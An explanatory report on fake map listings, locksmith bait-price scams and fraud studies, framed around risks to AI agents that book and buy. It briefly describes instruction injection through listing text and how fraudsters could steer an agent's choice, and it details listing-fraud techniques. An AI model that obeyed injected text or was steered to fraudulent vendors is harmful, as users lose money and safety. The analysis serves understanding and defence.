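# Fake business listings and manipulated search as attacks on AI agents that book and buy

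## How people and AI agents find and hire a business

A booking agent is an AI system that looks for a business or product on a user's behalf and then calls, reserves or buys. One that buys goods is usually called a shopping agent. Google, Meta and OpenAI all had one on the market by December 2026. These agents find businesses in the same places people do: search engines, review sites and, above all, business listings. A business listing is an entry on a map or directory service that gives a firm's name, address, phone number, category and reviews.

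Fraudsters have used those same places for years. They post fake listings, which may name a business that does not exist, show it in the wrong location, or belong to someone other than the business named. They also plant reviews and phone numbers, and abuse search engine optimization (SEO), the practice of shaping pages and listings so that search engines rank them higher. These methods developed around human customers looking for a locksmith, a repair or a hotel. How much they carry over to AI agents depends on which parts of finding and hiring a business the agent handles, and what information it has at each step.

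Someone locked out of a flat at eleven at night needs a locksmith quickly. Locksmithing is an emergency trade, a service people hire rarely and in a hurry, like towing or urgent plumbing, so the customer seldom has a business in mind or knows a fair price. The process has six stages: search, ranking, choice, contact, service at the door, and payment.

### Search and ranking

A person looking for a business types a few words into a phone, while an AI agent writes a similar query and sends it to a search engine or map service. In both cases the results come from business listings, so the person and the agent both depend on those listings being true.

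The owner of a business usually creates its listing. According to Google's *Add or claim your Business Profile*, the owner enters the business's details and then selects a way to verify it. Google decides which methods to offer. They include a code sent by phone, text or post, an email check, a video recording, and a live video call in which the owner shows the street outside, the tools of the trade and something only a manager could reach, such as a till or a storeroom. Some businesses have to pass more than one check. Google verifies some profiles instantly, but its review can take up to five business days. The checks establish that somebody controls a phone line, a mailbox or premises, but not that a locksmith, for example, is licensed or honest, and fraudsters still get fake listings through them.

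Ordinary users, as well as owners, can contribute to a business's listing on Google. They can add a missing place to the map, and Google's *Suggest edits to a place in search results* explains how they can correct a place's name, address, marker position or hours. Google also draws on crawled web pages, such as a firm's own site, and on data it licenses from third parties. Miriam Daniel, who runs Google Maps, put the number of contributors at more than 500 million. According to Daniel (2026), in *Ask Maps gets more helpful with food ordering and more*, a user in the United States can now suggest an edit in conversation with the Maps assistant or by uploading a photo of a shop sign. Google reviews these suggestions before it posts them. The finished listing combines information from all these sources and gives little indication of who supplied each detail.

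A large city may have dozens of locksmiths within reach, so the order of the results matters a good deal. Google tells owners that local ranking rests mainly on three factors:

- **Relevance** is how well the profile matches the search.
- **Distance** is how far the business is from the customer, or from Google's estimate of where the customer is.
- **Prominence** is how well known the business is. Google judges it partly by how many websites link to the business and how many reviews it has, and more reviews and better ratings can lift a listing.

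Businesses can't pay Google for a better local rank, and Google keeps the details of its algorithm confidential to make the system fairer. But the inputs are publicly known, and most come from people outside Google. The category and description come from the business's profile, the distance depends on the address in the listing, and the links and reviews come from across the web.

A locked-out customer will probably look at the top few search results and stop. An AI agent can go further down the list, reading twenty listings in the time a person takes to read three. But it also starts from the search results, in roughly the order they appear, and it cannot pick a locksmith who isn't among them.

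### Choice

A person choosing from the shortlist sees the star ratings, some reviews and photographs, and perhaps a price. They can also draw on everyday experience. They may have walked past the shop, or may notice that the van in the photo has no name on it.

A language-model agent works in a loop. Software gives the model the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and a list of tools for tasks such as searching, opening a page, filling in a form or dialling a number. The model writes a request to use one of these tools. The software carries it out and adds the result, usually text but sometimes a screenshot, to the model's context, the material from which the model produces its next step. After a few rounds, the context holds the user's request, search results and the contents of several pages, one after another. The model then names the business it has chosen.

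The model picks a locksmith by producing whatever continuation its training makes likely given everything in the context, so a change in the wording of one listing can change the pick. No fixed formula scores the locksmiths unless the developer has added one. A seller's description of itself, a customer's review and an independent article all reach the model as text, and the model has to work out from that text how much weight each deserves. The pages also share the context with the user's request, which makes instruction injection possible. In this attack, someone places a command addressed to the AI system in material that the system will read.

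Google has said little publicly about how its agents select a business. Srinivasan (2025) wrote in *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* that an upgraded Gemini model helps "identify the best stores to call", but did not define "best". An agent has more discretion when a user asks for a good locksmith than when a user asks for the two nearest garages, since the second request nearly determines the choice.

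### Contact, the door and the bill

People and AI agents both take the phone number from the listing. That number may connect them to a lead generator, a firm that collects customers' calls or details and sells them to whoever does the work. A person who calls may notice that the greeting doesn't include a company name or that the dispatcher is vague about the address.

Google's calling system, Duplex, works from a written brief that describes the job and the alternatives the user would accept, as GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026) explains. If a restaurant offers half past seven instead of seven and the brief allows it, Duplex can accept. If the request falls outside the brief, it ends the call and reports back. Specialist audio and timing models help it wait while a host checks the diary. GeekRadar describes no check on whether the person answering works for the business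 in the listing.

A customer trying to reach a business at eleven at night would probably have to call it themselves, because Google avoids late night and early morning when it calls businesses for users of Search and Maps. Google also does not offer these calls in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana or Nebraska.

The agent is not present when the locksmith arrives, so it is up to the customer to look at the van, ask for identification and insist on a written price before work begins. A business using a bait price wins the job with a low quote, then charges much more once the worker is on site. An agent that compared three quotes by phone knows only what each business said it would charge. The agent cannot send the worker away, though its record of the call may help in a later dispute.

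Customers usually pay a locksmith in person, but a shopping agent can buy goods online before anyone has seen them. For those purchases, the payment system protects the buyer through spending limits, requests for the user's approval, and the card's purchase protections.

### What the deployed products do

Most of the available products come from Google, whose calling technology predates the current generation of models. In 2018, Google Research's *Google Duplex* described a system that could converse only in narrow domains it had been deeply trained on, and gave calls to a hair salon and a restaurant as examples. In November 2025, Google added calls to shops to check stock. The user searches for, say, a toy "near me" and answers a few questions, and Google calls the shops it considers relevant (Google, 2025). In Tom's Guide's *I couldn’t find a Labubu toy anywhere*, a reviewer used the feature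 to look for a Labubu doll, and the caller introduced itself as an AI. Google also began rolling out agentic checkout that November. The user tracks an item and sets a price, and Google offers to buy the item on the merchant's site when its price falls far enough.

Google released "Call for Me" to Pixel 11 owners in September 2026 as an experiment for US subscribers. It can ask for service quotes and make bookings. According to *Gemini Can Now Make Phone Calls for You, Canada Has to Wait* (Blake, 2026), it calls from the user's own number and gives the user's name, so whoever answers learns both. The limits Blake lists include a ban on calls to emergency services and a daily quota, but no restriction on the time of day, so it is the Google product closest to the locksmith case.

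Two launches followed in November. On the 16th, Ask Maps, the conversational assistant in Google Maps, gained the ability to find appointments online or by phone for beauty, pet care, auto repair and home repair, in the United States only (Steele, 2026, *Google Maps expands Ask Maps with itineraries, list search, and appointment booking*). *Google Maps Adds AI Trip Itineraries and Appointment Booking for the Holidays* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives the example of a request for a four o'clock nail appointment, which returns open slots across nearby businesses. Ask Maps has handled takeaway food since August. The user selects the restaurant, the agent fills the cart, and the user completes the order.

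The next day Google made Tasks, its Gemini assistant's mode for carrying out errands, free in six countries. Josh Woodward, the Google vice president in charge of the app, described asking it to book a service for a minivan at one of the two nearest dealerships. Gemini found them on Google Maps, called both at once, waited on hold and booked a time in under five minutes, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026). On 20 November, Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini* described the engineering behind these calls. Tasks can also shop and pay, but it needs human approval before it gives out payment or private account details, Steele (2026) reported in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*.

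| Product | Who confirms | Can it pay? | Does it say it is automated? | What the user sees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-check calls | User starts the request; Google picks the shops | No, it gathers information | Yes | Summary by text or email | Google, Tom's Guide |
| Agentic checkout | User confirms purchase and shipping details | Yes, through Google Pay | No call involved | Price alert, then a request to confirm | Srinivasan |
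| Call for Me | User taps to start the call | No | Yes, and that it is recording | Number and details beforehand; live transcript, with the option to take over; recording afterwards | Blake |
| Ask Maps appointments | User asks and receives a choice of slots | Launch reports mention no payment | Launch reports do not cover it | Open slots at nearby businesses | Steele, Newsroom America |
| Duplex calls in Tasks | User approves the brief | No | Yes, and that the line is recorded | Number and details beforehand; summary and transcript afterwards | GeekRadar |
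| Purchases in Tasks | User, before the agent clicks "Buy" | Yes, within a cap the user can set | No call involved | Receipts and tracking in Google Wallet | Newsroom America |

*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, 2026) reported that on 2 December OpenAI opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, using the accounts the user has connected. The user's choice of accounts is therefore an early limit on what a Dot can spend.

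Google's products all ask the user to confirm before they spend money, and the phone agents cannot read out a card number. This prevents one easy fraud, in which a fake business takes a deposit from the agent over the phone, though the user may still pay the deposit later. It is less clear whether confirmation helps the user avoid a fraudulent vendor. Someone approving a Duplex call sees the number Gemini is about to dial, but that number came from a listing, and few people could tell a locksmith's real number from a fraudster's. Tasks will call only verified US businesses, so the quality of Google's verification matters more than the user's confirmation.

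TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* reported that businesses can opt out of Google's calls, and that some hung up on Meta's agent, Muse, once they realized they were talking to an AI. If many honest firms refuse such calls, a larger share of the businesses that answer may be fraudulent, since fraudsters have a strong incentive to pick up.

### To be found, to be chosen, to be paid

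An attacker trying to make money from this process has three aims, and a trick that achieves one may not help with the others.

To be found, an attacker needs a listing or page that ranks high enough in search results for a person or agent to read it. Attackers have long used fake listings and abusive SEO to do this, and these methods should work about as well on an agent as on a person when both use the same results.

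To be chosen, the attacker's listing must then win the comparison with other businesses. Agents differ most from people at this step because they decide from text. Experiments often report an attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the agent picks the option the attacker wants. This rate measures success at this step only.

An attacker makes money when a customer pays or when someone buys the customer's details. A lead generator can earn its fee as soon as the customer calls. A fake online shop that the agent picks earns nothing if the user checks the confirmation screen and declines. A dishonest locksmith doesn't need access to the agent's payment system, because the customer pays by card at the door.

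## Fake business listings on map services

A fraudster posing as a locksmith needs a listing near the people who are locked out. Listings on Google Maps are free to create, and few customers of emergency trades see the address because the tradesperson comes to them. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers, search consultants and journalists tried to estimate how many Google Maps listings were fake. Their estimates range from a fraction of one per cent to 11 million listings, and much of the difference arises because they counted different things.

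### Four kinds of fake

A listing can give a name, a map pin and a local phone number for a business that does not exist. The number may ring at a call centre that passes the job to an unlicensed worker. Some fraudsters also extort money from real firms by threatening to swamp them with fake competitors, according to The Map Room's *Millions of Business Listings on Google Maps Are Fake* (2019).

A real business listed at a false address is harder to judge, because it may do decent work. Joy Hawkins, who owns a local search agency, described a law firm with two lawyers and more than 20 listings at rented virtual offices, some so far apart that the lawyers would have to fly between them (Hawkins, in *Is Google really keeping fake listings off Google Maps?*). Firms do this to rank higher, since Google favours businesses near the searcher and extra listings put a firm near more searchers. In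 MarTech's *Millions of fake Google Maps listings hurt real business and consumers*, Chris Silver Smith, who once worked on a deal between a yellow-pages company and Google Maps, argued that Google's weighting of physical premises pushes tradespeople who don't need an office to list one anyway.

A hijacked listing shows a real business's name with someone else's phone number. *Millions of business listings on Google Maps filled with fake addresses*, Copeland and Bindley's 2019 Wall Street Journal investigation, describes how Nancy Carter, a retired federal employee in Virginia with a stuck garage door, searched Google for a repair firm she had used before and called the number on its listing. The man who arrived in an unmarked van had put his own number there. He asked for $728, almost twice what earlier repairs had cost, and demanded cash or a personal cheque. Carter refused, and he kept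 returning to demand payment for a repair so poor that it had to be redone, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Millions of Business Listings on Google Maps Are Fake and Google Profits*. Choosing a firm she knew did not protect her, and a booking agent told to "call the people we used last time" would probably look up the same listing and dial the same number, unless it had saved the firm's real number. Google found both invented and hijacked businesses among the more than 10,000 listings behind a lawsuit it filed in 2025, CBS News reported in *Google finds 10,000 fake listings on Google Maps*.

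The last kind diverts bookings for a commission. Hawkins described marketing companies that copy a restaurant's website, add their own ordering link, take ownership of the restaurant's listing and charge the restaurant for every order. The diner still gets the right meal from the right restaurant, but the restaurant loses part of the bill. An agent that booked through such a listing would correctly report success, and neither it nor the user would have reason to look further.

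### What Google's own records showed

The most detailed evidence on fake map listings is about a decade old. *Pinning Down Abuse on Google Maps* (Huang, Grundman and colleagues, 2017) used Google's internal records, and four of its seven authors worked at Google, with the other three at the University of California, San Diego. The study covered every listing that an owner had registered and that appeared on Maps at any point between 1 June 2014 and 30 September 2015, and used a snapshot from 7 January 2016 to check each listing's status. Google had suspended more than 100,000 of them. The exact number is confidential, as is the number that stayed up.

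The study calls a listing "abusive" if Google had ever suspended it for deceptive, misleading or harmful content, and counts every other active listing as legitimate. Huang and colleagues assumed that few of the suspended listings belonged to honest firms, since owners had had months to appeal. They had no way to estimate how many fakes Google had missed. Checking a sample by hand, as researchers do with email spam, works badly for businesses. A street photograph may be out of date, and it can't show whether a given suite exists. If a locksmith's listing gives only a phone number, the only sure way to check it is to hire the locksmith.

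Google stopped 84.7% of the abusive registrations before any user could see them. The study covers the other 15.3%, so its roughly 100,000 published fakes imply more than 650,000 attempts in sixteen months. Among the published fakes that Google later caught, the median time from creation to suspension was 8.6 days. Fakes that Google never caught have no suspension date, so they can't lengthen that median. Fraudsters made up for the short lifetimes by publishing tens of thousands of new abusive listings a month, with a peak in June 2015.

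Locksmiths made up 25.7% of the abusive listings, and other contractors, such as plumbers and electricians, made up 14.6%. Restaurants and other food businesses made up 7.3%, and hotels 5.4%. Of the abusive listings, 56.5% gave addresses in the United States, and 43.9% of those were for locksmiths. India was the next most common country, but almost none of the abusive listings there were for locksmiths.

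Hawkins doubted that the locksmith share reveals much about where the fraud is. She argued that Google had been much harsher on locksmiths than on other trades, so more of their listings were suspended. Such a bias is possible, because any count of suspensions also depends on enforcement. But she was writing in April 2017 about "the last year", and the study's listings date from 2014 and 2015, so the crackdown she described can explain little of the result.

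### How the fakes passed verification

During the study period, Google's standard way to verify a new listing was to mail a postcard with a code, which the owner typed into a web form. If a business was already on the map but had no owner attached, Google could instead make an automated call to the business's phone number, provided the number came from a source Google trusted.

Fraudsters used the post for 79.8% of the abusive listings that came through one of these two routes. Huang and colleagues left out the 36.6% of all abusive listings that came through outdated or special-request methods. Their findings about addresses therefore come from American listings verified by post.

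Many fraudsters received the cards at a rented postbox, often at a UPS store, and used it to verify dozens or hundreds of businesses by varying the suite number. Huang and colleagues called any address with ten or more listings a verification hub. A quarter of abusive listings came from hubs, compared with 1% of active listings. Google could not simply ban shared addresses, because lawyers and accountants share office buildings too. About two-thirds of the listings at addresses with 11 to 100 listings were legitimate, but almost all of those at addresses with more than 100 were abusive.

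Fraudsters who wanted calls from the whole country also had to move their listings away from the postboxes used to verify them. Google allowed a business to move within its ZIP code without a new postcard. It also let owners correct an address that the postal service could read but Google's software could not, and it trusted them to place the pin correctly. Google meant this second rule to improve its maps, but it let a fraudster verify a listing in one state and then move it to another. Huang and colleagues traced one locksmith from a UPS store in White Plains, New York, to a claimed address in Yadkinville, North Carolina. Among abusive locksmiths verified by post, 80.4% later changed ZIP code, compared with 9.7% of active locksmiths. A small manual sample of active listings suggested that most honest moves were to a neighbouring ZIP code.

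Besides changing addresses, fraudsters switched one in ten abusive listings to an unrelated business category after verification, and three-quarters of those became locksmith listings. The researchers guessed that fraudsters expected a new restaurant to attract less scrutiny than a new locksmith.

Phone numbers were easier to get than addresses. Of the abusive locksmiths, 90.6% listed internet phone numbers, which are cheap, disposable and look local to the caller. Anecdotal evidence suggested that many of these numbers led to call centres that referred customers on, as lead generators do.

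None of this was necessary for the commission schemes, because a hijacked hotel has a real address. According to Google's internal reports, the fraudster claimed the hotel's listing online, waited for Google's postcard to reach the front desk, then phoned and tricked an employee into revealing the code. The difference shows up clearly in the rates at which abusive and active listings in the United States had each warning sign:

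| Warning sign | Abusive locksmiths | Active locksmiths | Abusive hotels | Active hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified by post at a hub | 31.2% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Changed ZIP code after verification | 80.4% | 9.7% | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| Switched from an unrelated category | 16.8% | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Internet phone number | 90.6% | 33.7% | 6.4% | 6.2% |

Every sign helps distinguish fraudulent locksmith listings from legitimate ones, but for hotels the phone number doesn't help and a change of ZIP code barely does. A filter that Google tuned to catch fake locksmiths would have missed most of the hotel fraud.

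Google closed several of these gaps while the research was under way. It limited how many postcards it would send to one address, began ignoring invented suite numbers and deliberately garbled spellings, restricted address changes made without a new check, and started checking other changes that owners made after verification. In *Keeping fake listings off Google Maps*, the company's announcement of the study, Grundman and Thomas (2017) wrote that Google was also piloting a stricter "advanced verification" for locksmiths and plumbers. They reported that the number of abusive listings had fallen 70% since June 2015, and that people saw such listings 70% less often.

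The timing supports Google's account, since new abusive listings began to decline in July 2015, when Google introduced a new defence. But Google based the 70% on its own detections, and that count falls when fraudsters learn to avoid detection as well as when they give up. In the same announcement, Google said it disables 85% of fake listings before they appear. Hawkins pointed out that this is 85% of the fakes Google catches, and that the share of all fakes could be much lower.

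### How often people saw them

A fake on the fortieth page of results harms nobody, so Huang and colleagues went beyond counting listings. Google's records include impressions, the number of times each listing appeared in the results of a location-based search. From these and the listing counts, the researchers calculated three measures for each category of business in the United States:

- Category impressions: the impressions that went to abusive listings in a category, divided by all impressions in that category.
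- Aggregate impressions: the impressions that went to abusive listings in a category, divided by the impressions of abusive listings in every category.
- Abuse likelihood: the abusive listings live in a category on a given day, divided by all listings live in that category that day, then averaged over the study period.

| Category | Category impressions | Aggregate impressions | Abuse likelihood |
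|---|---|---|---|
| Locksmiths | 11.1% | 1.7% | 42.7% |
| Other contractors | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Car repair, towing and dealers | 0.3% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Food | 1.1% | 47.1% | 0.3% |
| Hotels | 0.5% | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| All businesses | 0.5% | 100% | 0.4% |

On an average day, Google had suspended or would later suspend more than two in five of the American locksmith listings on its map. Yet only one in nine of the locksmith results shown to people was abusive. Abuse likelihood gives each listing the same weight, while category impressions reflect Google's ranking. Together, the two figures imply that an abusive locksmith listing appeared in results about one-sixth as often as a legitimate one on the same day. Google's ranking probably explains much of this difference, since a week-old listing has had little time to gather links and reviews. Fraudsters also scattered listings over wide areas,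 and some must have been in places where few people search.

Restaurants showed the opposite pattern. Abusive food listings made up 0.3% of the category's listings but received 1.1% of its impressions, so on average each appeared three or four times as often as an ordinary one. That makes sense if fraudsters were taking over the listings of real restaurants that people already wanted to find.

The average of 0.5% across all businesses therefore mostly reflects commission schemes. Food and hotels account for 53.5% of abusive impressions, against 3.5% for locksmiths and other contractors combined. Locksmiths barely affect the average because few people search for them. The study's figures imply that all locksmith listings, honest and abusive, received fewer than one in a thousand impressions. Someone who is locked out faces the locksmith rate rather than the average, and that rate also varied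 widely by place. In New York City 15.6% of locksmith results were abusive, and in West Harrison, a small community north of the city, 83.3% were.

A booking agent that reads further down the results than a person would loses some of the protection that ranking provides. The share of fake listings it sees should rise from 11.1% towards 42.7%, so the higher figure may be the better guide for such an agent.

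The same figures show roughly how much a warning sign raises the chance that a listing is abusive. For a locksmith listing, that chance starts at 42.7%. Learning that the listing uses an internet phone number raises it only to about 67%, because a third of honest locksmiths use them too. Learning that the listing changed ZIP code after verification raises it to about 86%. An agent could look up the type of phone number, but only Google can use its records of the address history.

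### The dispute over the 0.5%

Google's announcement said that "fewer than 0.5% of local searches lead to fake listings", but the study's average was a share of impressions, not searches. One search can show many listings, and each counts as an impression. If every search returned three results and 0.5% of results were abusive, as many as 1.5% of searches could include a fake. With twenty results per search, the maximum would be 10%. Neither the study nor the announcement gives the true share, which depends on how often fakes appear together in the same searches.

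Mike Blumenthal, a search consultant who had tracked false listings on Google for years, made the more damaging objection. *Spam In, Garbage Out* (Blumenthal, 2017) compares Google to a police officer who watches a road for an hour, misses some speeding cars, and reports the number of tickets as the number of speeders. The study includes only the fakes that Google caught, so 0.5% is the lowest possible estimate of how often people saw one. Huang and colleagues had acknowledged this limitation in their paper, but Google's announcement left it out.

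Blumenthal also thought the definition was too narrow. It covered gross breaches of Google's rules but not real businesses that stuff search terms into their names or buy reviews. He suggested that a chiropractor with 100 fake reviews may do more harm than a locksmith with a fake address. This is a fair criticism of Google's broader claims to have cleaned up its map, but stuffed names and bought reviews are a different kind of deception from a false location or owner.

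One of his criticisms was mistaken. The 0.5% comes from Google's recorded impressions, so it already allows for fakes that rank unusually well or badly. He believed that the researchers had made no effort to use this data and had assumed every listing was equally visible, but that assumption applies only to abuse likelihood.

Blumenthal looked to San Diego for evidence of the fakes that Google had missed. Google tested advanced verification there in November 2016, and plumbers and locksmiths had until 10 November to pass or lose their listings. In *Google's advanced verification test in San Diego*, Hawkins counted at least 60 plumbers in the local results on the day before the deadline and seven afterwards. Blumenthal assumed that most of the missing listings were fakes that Google had trusted throughout the study period.

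The test can't support that number. All seven remaining plumbers had a storefront, and Google had removed plumbers without one from these results, including any who ran legitimate businesses from home. Blumenthal himself reported in *Google Expanding Advanced Verification & HSA to Los Angeles* that the tests had removed just under 90% of the city's locksmith listings and that some had since returned.

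Still, his argument holds even if only one in ten of the plumbers who disappeared was fake. Fakes would then have made up about 9% of the original list, while the study's abuse likelihood for contractors other than locksmiths was 0.7%. The comparison is loose, because San Diego is only one city and the test came a year after the study period, but it suggests that Google was missing far more fake plumbers than it caught.

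Copeland and Bindley criticized the study on different grounds. They wrote that Google had supplied limited data and diluted it with restaurants, hotels and other businesses that rarely post false locations, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Millions of Business Listings On Google Maps Are Fake*. They are right about false addresses, since the average is a poor guide to trades in which a false address is profitable. But restaurants did not pull the 0.5% down. The share of restaurant impressions that were abusive was more than double the average, and removing restaurants from the calculation would lower the overall figure to about 0.3%. The average is flawed because it combines two frauds, one that costs restaurants a commission and another that sends a stranger to somebody's home.

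The Journal reported that Google had paid for the study, and MarTech noted that Huang had been a paid Google intern at the time. In the MarTech article, Huang described the work as "eyeballing in a scientific manner". UC San Diego's *Pinning Down Abuse on Google Maps* credits part of the funding to the National Science Foundation, a US government agency. Google's involvement is a reason for caution about the headline finding, but the paper contains plenty that is awkward for the company, including the 42.7% figure and the loophole that Google had built itself. The bigger problem is that outsiders can't check the work while the underlying counts stay confidential.

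### The estimate of 11 million

The Journal reported that Google Maps had roughly 11 million false listings on any given day, with hundreds of thousands of new ones appearing each month. Copeland and Bindley got the 11 million figure by surveying online advertising specialists whom Google had identified as skilled at fighting fraud, according to the passage quoted by The Map Room. The specialists also judged that most of the listed contractors, electricians, towing and car repair services, movers and lawyers were not at their pinned locations. They knew the problem well, but they worked mostly on the worst-affected trades, so their estimate may not hold for the whole map. The published extracts don't explain how they arrived at a total.

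If between 200,000 and 900,000 fakes appear each month and 11 million are up at any time, the average fake must last about one to five years. But the fakes in Google's records lasted a median of 8.6 days. Both can be true if Google catches careless fraudsters within days and leaves the rest up almost indefinitely, which is roughly what Hawkins described when she wrote that listings at virtual offices seem to go "completely undetected". Otherwise, one of the specialists' two numbers is wrong.

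The reporters also ran small checks of their own. Of the top 20 results for plumbers in parts of New York City, 13 had false addresses, and only two met Google's requirement that a pin mark a place open to customers, according to WARC, a marketing research service. In Mountain View, the reporters looked up a dozen addresses listed for personal-injury lawyers and found one real office. Another address belonged to a Viennese patisserie, according to an extract on Slashdot. A seller in Pennsylvania told the Journal that he could place up to 3,800 fake listings a day at $99 each, though he had a commercial reason to exaggerate.

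These checks show that false addresses were common in certain trades and cities, but the results can't be scaled up to the whole map. The checks also don't distinguish a fraudster from a competent plumber who works from home and wants to appear in a busier district. That difference determines whether a customer gets the job done at a fair price, but a count of false listings includes both, so the 11 million figure should not be read as 11 million frauds.

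Google answered that fake profiles were "a small percentage" of the businesses on its map, but gave no total. It had removed more than 3 million of them in 2018, over 90% before any user could see them, so the public might have seen fewer than 300,000 before they were removed. More than 250,000 of the removals followed user reports. Google declined to describe its methods in detail, saying that fraudsters would learn from them.

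The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. In the same reply, Google said it had added more than 200 million places to Maps over the years. Eleven million would be about 5.5% of that, which a company could reasonably call a small percentage, though it would still be many times the 0.4% of American listings that Huang and colleagues classed as abusive. If most of the 11 million were listings for emergency trades and lawyers, as the specialists believed, most towing listings could be false even if the share across the whole map was low.

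No independent count since 2019 appears to have established how many listings are fake. Reports of individual waves continue. In June 2020 the search consultant Ben Fisher described thousands of new garage-door listings with fake websites appearing across the United States within a few days, and Google said it was looking into them (Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Investigating Garage Door Spam* (2020)). Google now reports removing far more fake profiles a year than in 2018, with 13 million removed in 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Maps Blocked 292 Million Reviews & Removed 13 Million Fake Profiles*. The rise could reflect more fraud, better detection or both, and it doesn't show how many fakes remain. To find out, someone would have to draw a random sample of listings in a single trade and city, visit the addresses and hire the people who answer the phone.

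## Locksmith and repair scams

Scammers who use fake locksmith listings usually profit by quoting a low price over the phone and demanding a much higher one at the door. David Segal described the method in a New York Times investigation in January 2016, and officials and consumer groups in the United States and Britain have reported much the same scheme before and since.

### From a cheap quote to a large bill

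The operator first fills the search results. One company can post hundreds of listings under different names, each with a local phone number, and can also buy advertisements. The Washington Attorney General cited a New York Times report that the review site Yelp listed nearly 3,000 locksmiths for Seattle, few of which were in the city.

These listings can pass a casual check, such as comparing a company's website with Google Maps. Segal and a locksmith from the Phoenix suburbs drove to one of six addresses on the website of a company called Locksmith Force and found a low white wall beside a highway. The website and the street-level photograph on Google Maps had both placed a pinkish two-storey building there.

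The phone numbers lead to a call centre, often in another state or country. The person who answers gives a bait price, typically between $35 and $90 in Segal's account, and sends the customer's details to a subcontractor, usually by text. The subcontractor arrives and says the job is harder than expected. He may insist on drilling, which destroys the lock, so the customer has to buy a new one too. The bill comes to three or four times the estimate, and sometimes much more. Anna Pietro called the locksmith closest to her home near Dallas and was told to pay $350 in cash, about seven times the price quoted on the phone.

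Most people pay, partly because they want to get indoors. Some workers add to the pressure. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Out-of-State Companies Posing as Local Locksmiths* describes contractors who damaged property or demanded hundreds of dollars more than the quote before starting work.

The most recent prices come from Britain. Cavaglieri's *Which? warns of locksmith 'bait-and-switch' traps*, published by a consumer group on 1 December 2026, describes an elderly couple in Somerset who clicked on the top Google result, which advertised prices from £39. The locksmith charged separately for a lock (£95), its mechanism (£225), labour (£185) and an emergency call-out (£100). The bill came to £726 with tax. A reputable local firm told their daughter it would have charged no more than £200. In Bolton, a couple locked out with their two-year-old granddaughter agreed to a call-out charge of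 about £50 but ended up paying £456. They said the worker drilled the lock straight away, which is generally a last resort.

The two invoices named different companies but listed the same phone number. When Which? rang it, a man answered for a third company, said he only worked in the call centre, and hung up.

One of those low prices was a starting price and the other a call-out charge, so the company could later say it had never promised to do the whole job for that amount. Customers complained about these cases, so they show how wide the gap between the advertised price and the final bill can get, not what a typical customer pays. The Master Locksmiths Association, a British trade body, said reports of scams rose 136% in the first half of 2026 compared with 2025, but press coverage may have prompted some of those reports.

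The low price can't be real, because the advertising alone costs more. Segal found that nearly all the locksmith ads on Google promised service for about $19, while each click cost the advertiser about $30. Even if every click led to a job, a company that charged $19 would lose $11 before paying the worker. At any realistic rate, the bill has to be far above the advertised price. If one click in three led to a job, for example, the ads would cost $90 per job, and a company that split the bill evenly with its worker would have to charge $180 just to cover them. Fake map listings are a valuable addition to the ads because they bring in calls without a charge per click.

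A bait price also works especially well on anyone who chooses by price. A booking agent that phones several locksmiths and takes the lowest quote would pick the £39 advertiser over a firm that honestly quoted £200. Comparing more quotes makes this worse because each extra call is another chance to reach someone lying about the price.

### Overcharging, selling leads and impersonation

A company that overcharges customers on site splits the payment with the worker it sends, so it earns more whenever the worker adds a charge. It has little reason to care whether the customer calls again.

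A lead generator's income does not depend on the final bill, and the buyer of the customer's details may be a competent locksmith who charges fairly. The Ohio Attorney General's *Beware* (2016) describes a Portland-area operation that advertised under names suggesting a base in Columbus or Dayton. Calls went to an out-of-state call centre, which referred the work to a contractor. In such cases the customer doesn't know who is coming, and a contractor who has paid for the lead has a reason to recover the cost through the bill.

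An impersonator takes calls meant for a firm the customer chose by name, as happened with Nancy Carter's garage door. The real firm loses the job and may get blamed for the impersonator's bad work. Reading reviews does not protect the customer, because the reviews may be genuine but describe the real firm's work.

Most large operations seem to combine these methods. The most detailed account of one comes from lawsuits against B.E.S.T. GDR, a Chicago-area company that does business as Premium Home Service, and its owner. The US government and the state of Illinois sued together in May 2026, after a referral from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Minnesota brought a parallel case. The accusations remain unproven, and the FTC listed the federal case as pending in June 2026.

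The Department of Justice alleges that Premium Home Service created more than 15,000 fake profiles on Google Search and Maps. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026) says the company had more than 7,600 phone numbers in over 250 area codes. A supposed electrician in Texas had the address of a donut shop, and a heating firm in Woodstock, Illinois, had the address of the fountain in the town square.

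According to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Complaint*, call centre staff, many of them in the Philippines, could tell from the number dialled which invented firm the caller wanted, and they answered in that firm's name. If an AI agent had begun its call by asking whether it had reached the listed business, they would have said yes.

The staff then promised a technician, usually within a three-hour window the same day, often without knowing whether anyone was free. They asked for a visit fee of $49 to $149, or an annual membership at about the same price, and usually took card details for the membership during the call. The company looked for a local contractor only after making the appointment. Google's phone agents cannot read out a card number, so the staff could not have sold them a membership during the call, but could probably still have booked a visit.

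The company could profit from this arrangement without a bait price, because it could keep the fee even when the contractor did poor work or nobody came. A Minnesota customer with a flooded basement paid more than $370, and the basement flooded again the next day. The company told her the visit had only been "diagnostic", and she paid another plumber $400 to replace the pump. In Illinois, a contractor charged a customer $175 on top of the membership fee for 10 to 15 minutes' work on a heating thermostat. Soon afterwards, the wall behind it was hot and smoking. A Texas customer whose electrician never appeared drove to the listed address to ask for his money back and found the donut shop. He had to send more than 20 emails to get a refund.

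The government alleges that since 2018 the company has deceived well over 100,000 consumers and taken tens of millions of dollars. Each fee was modest, so the alleged scheme depended on volume, which explains the thousands of listings.

### Google v. Asayag

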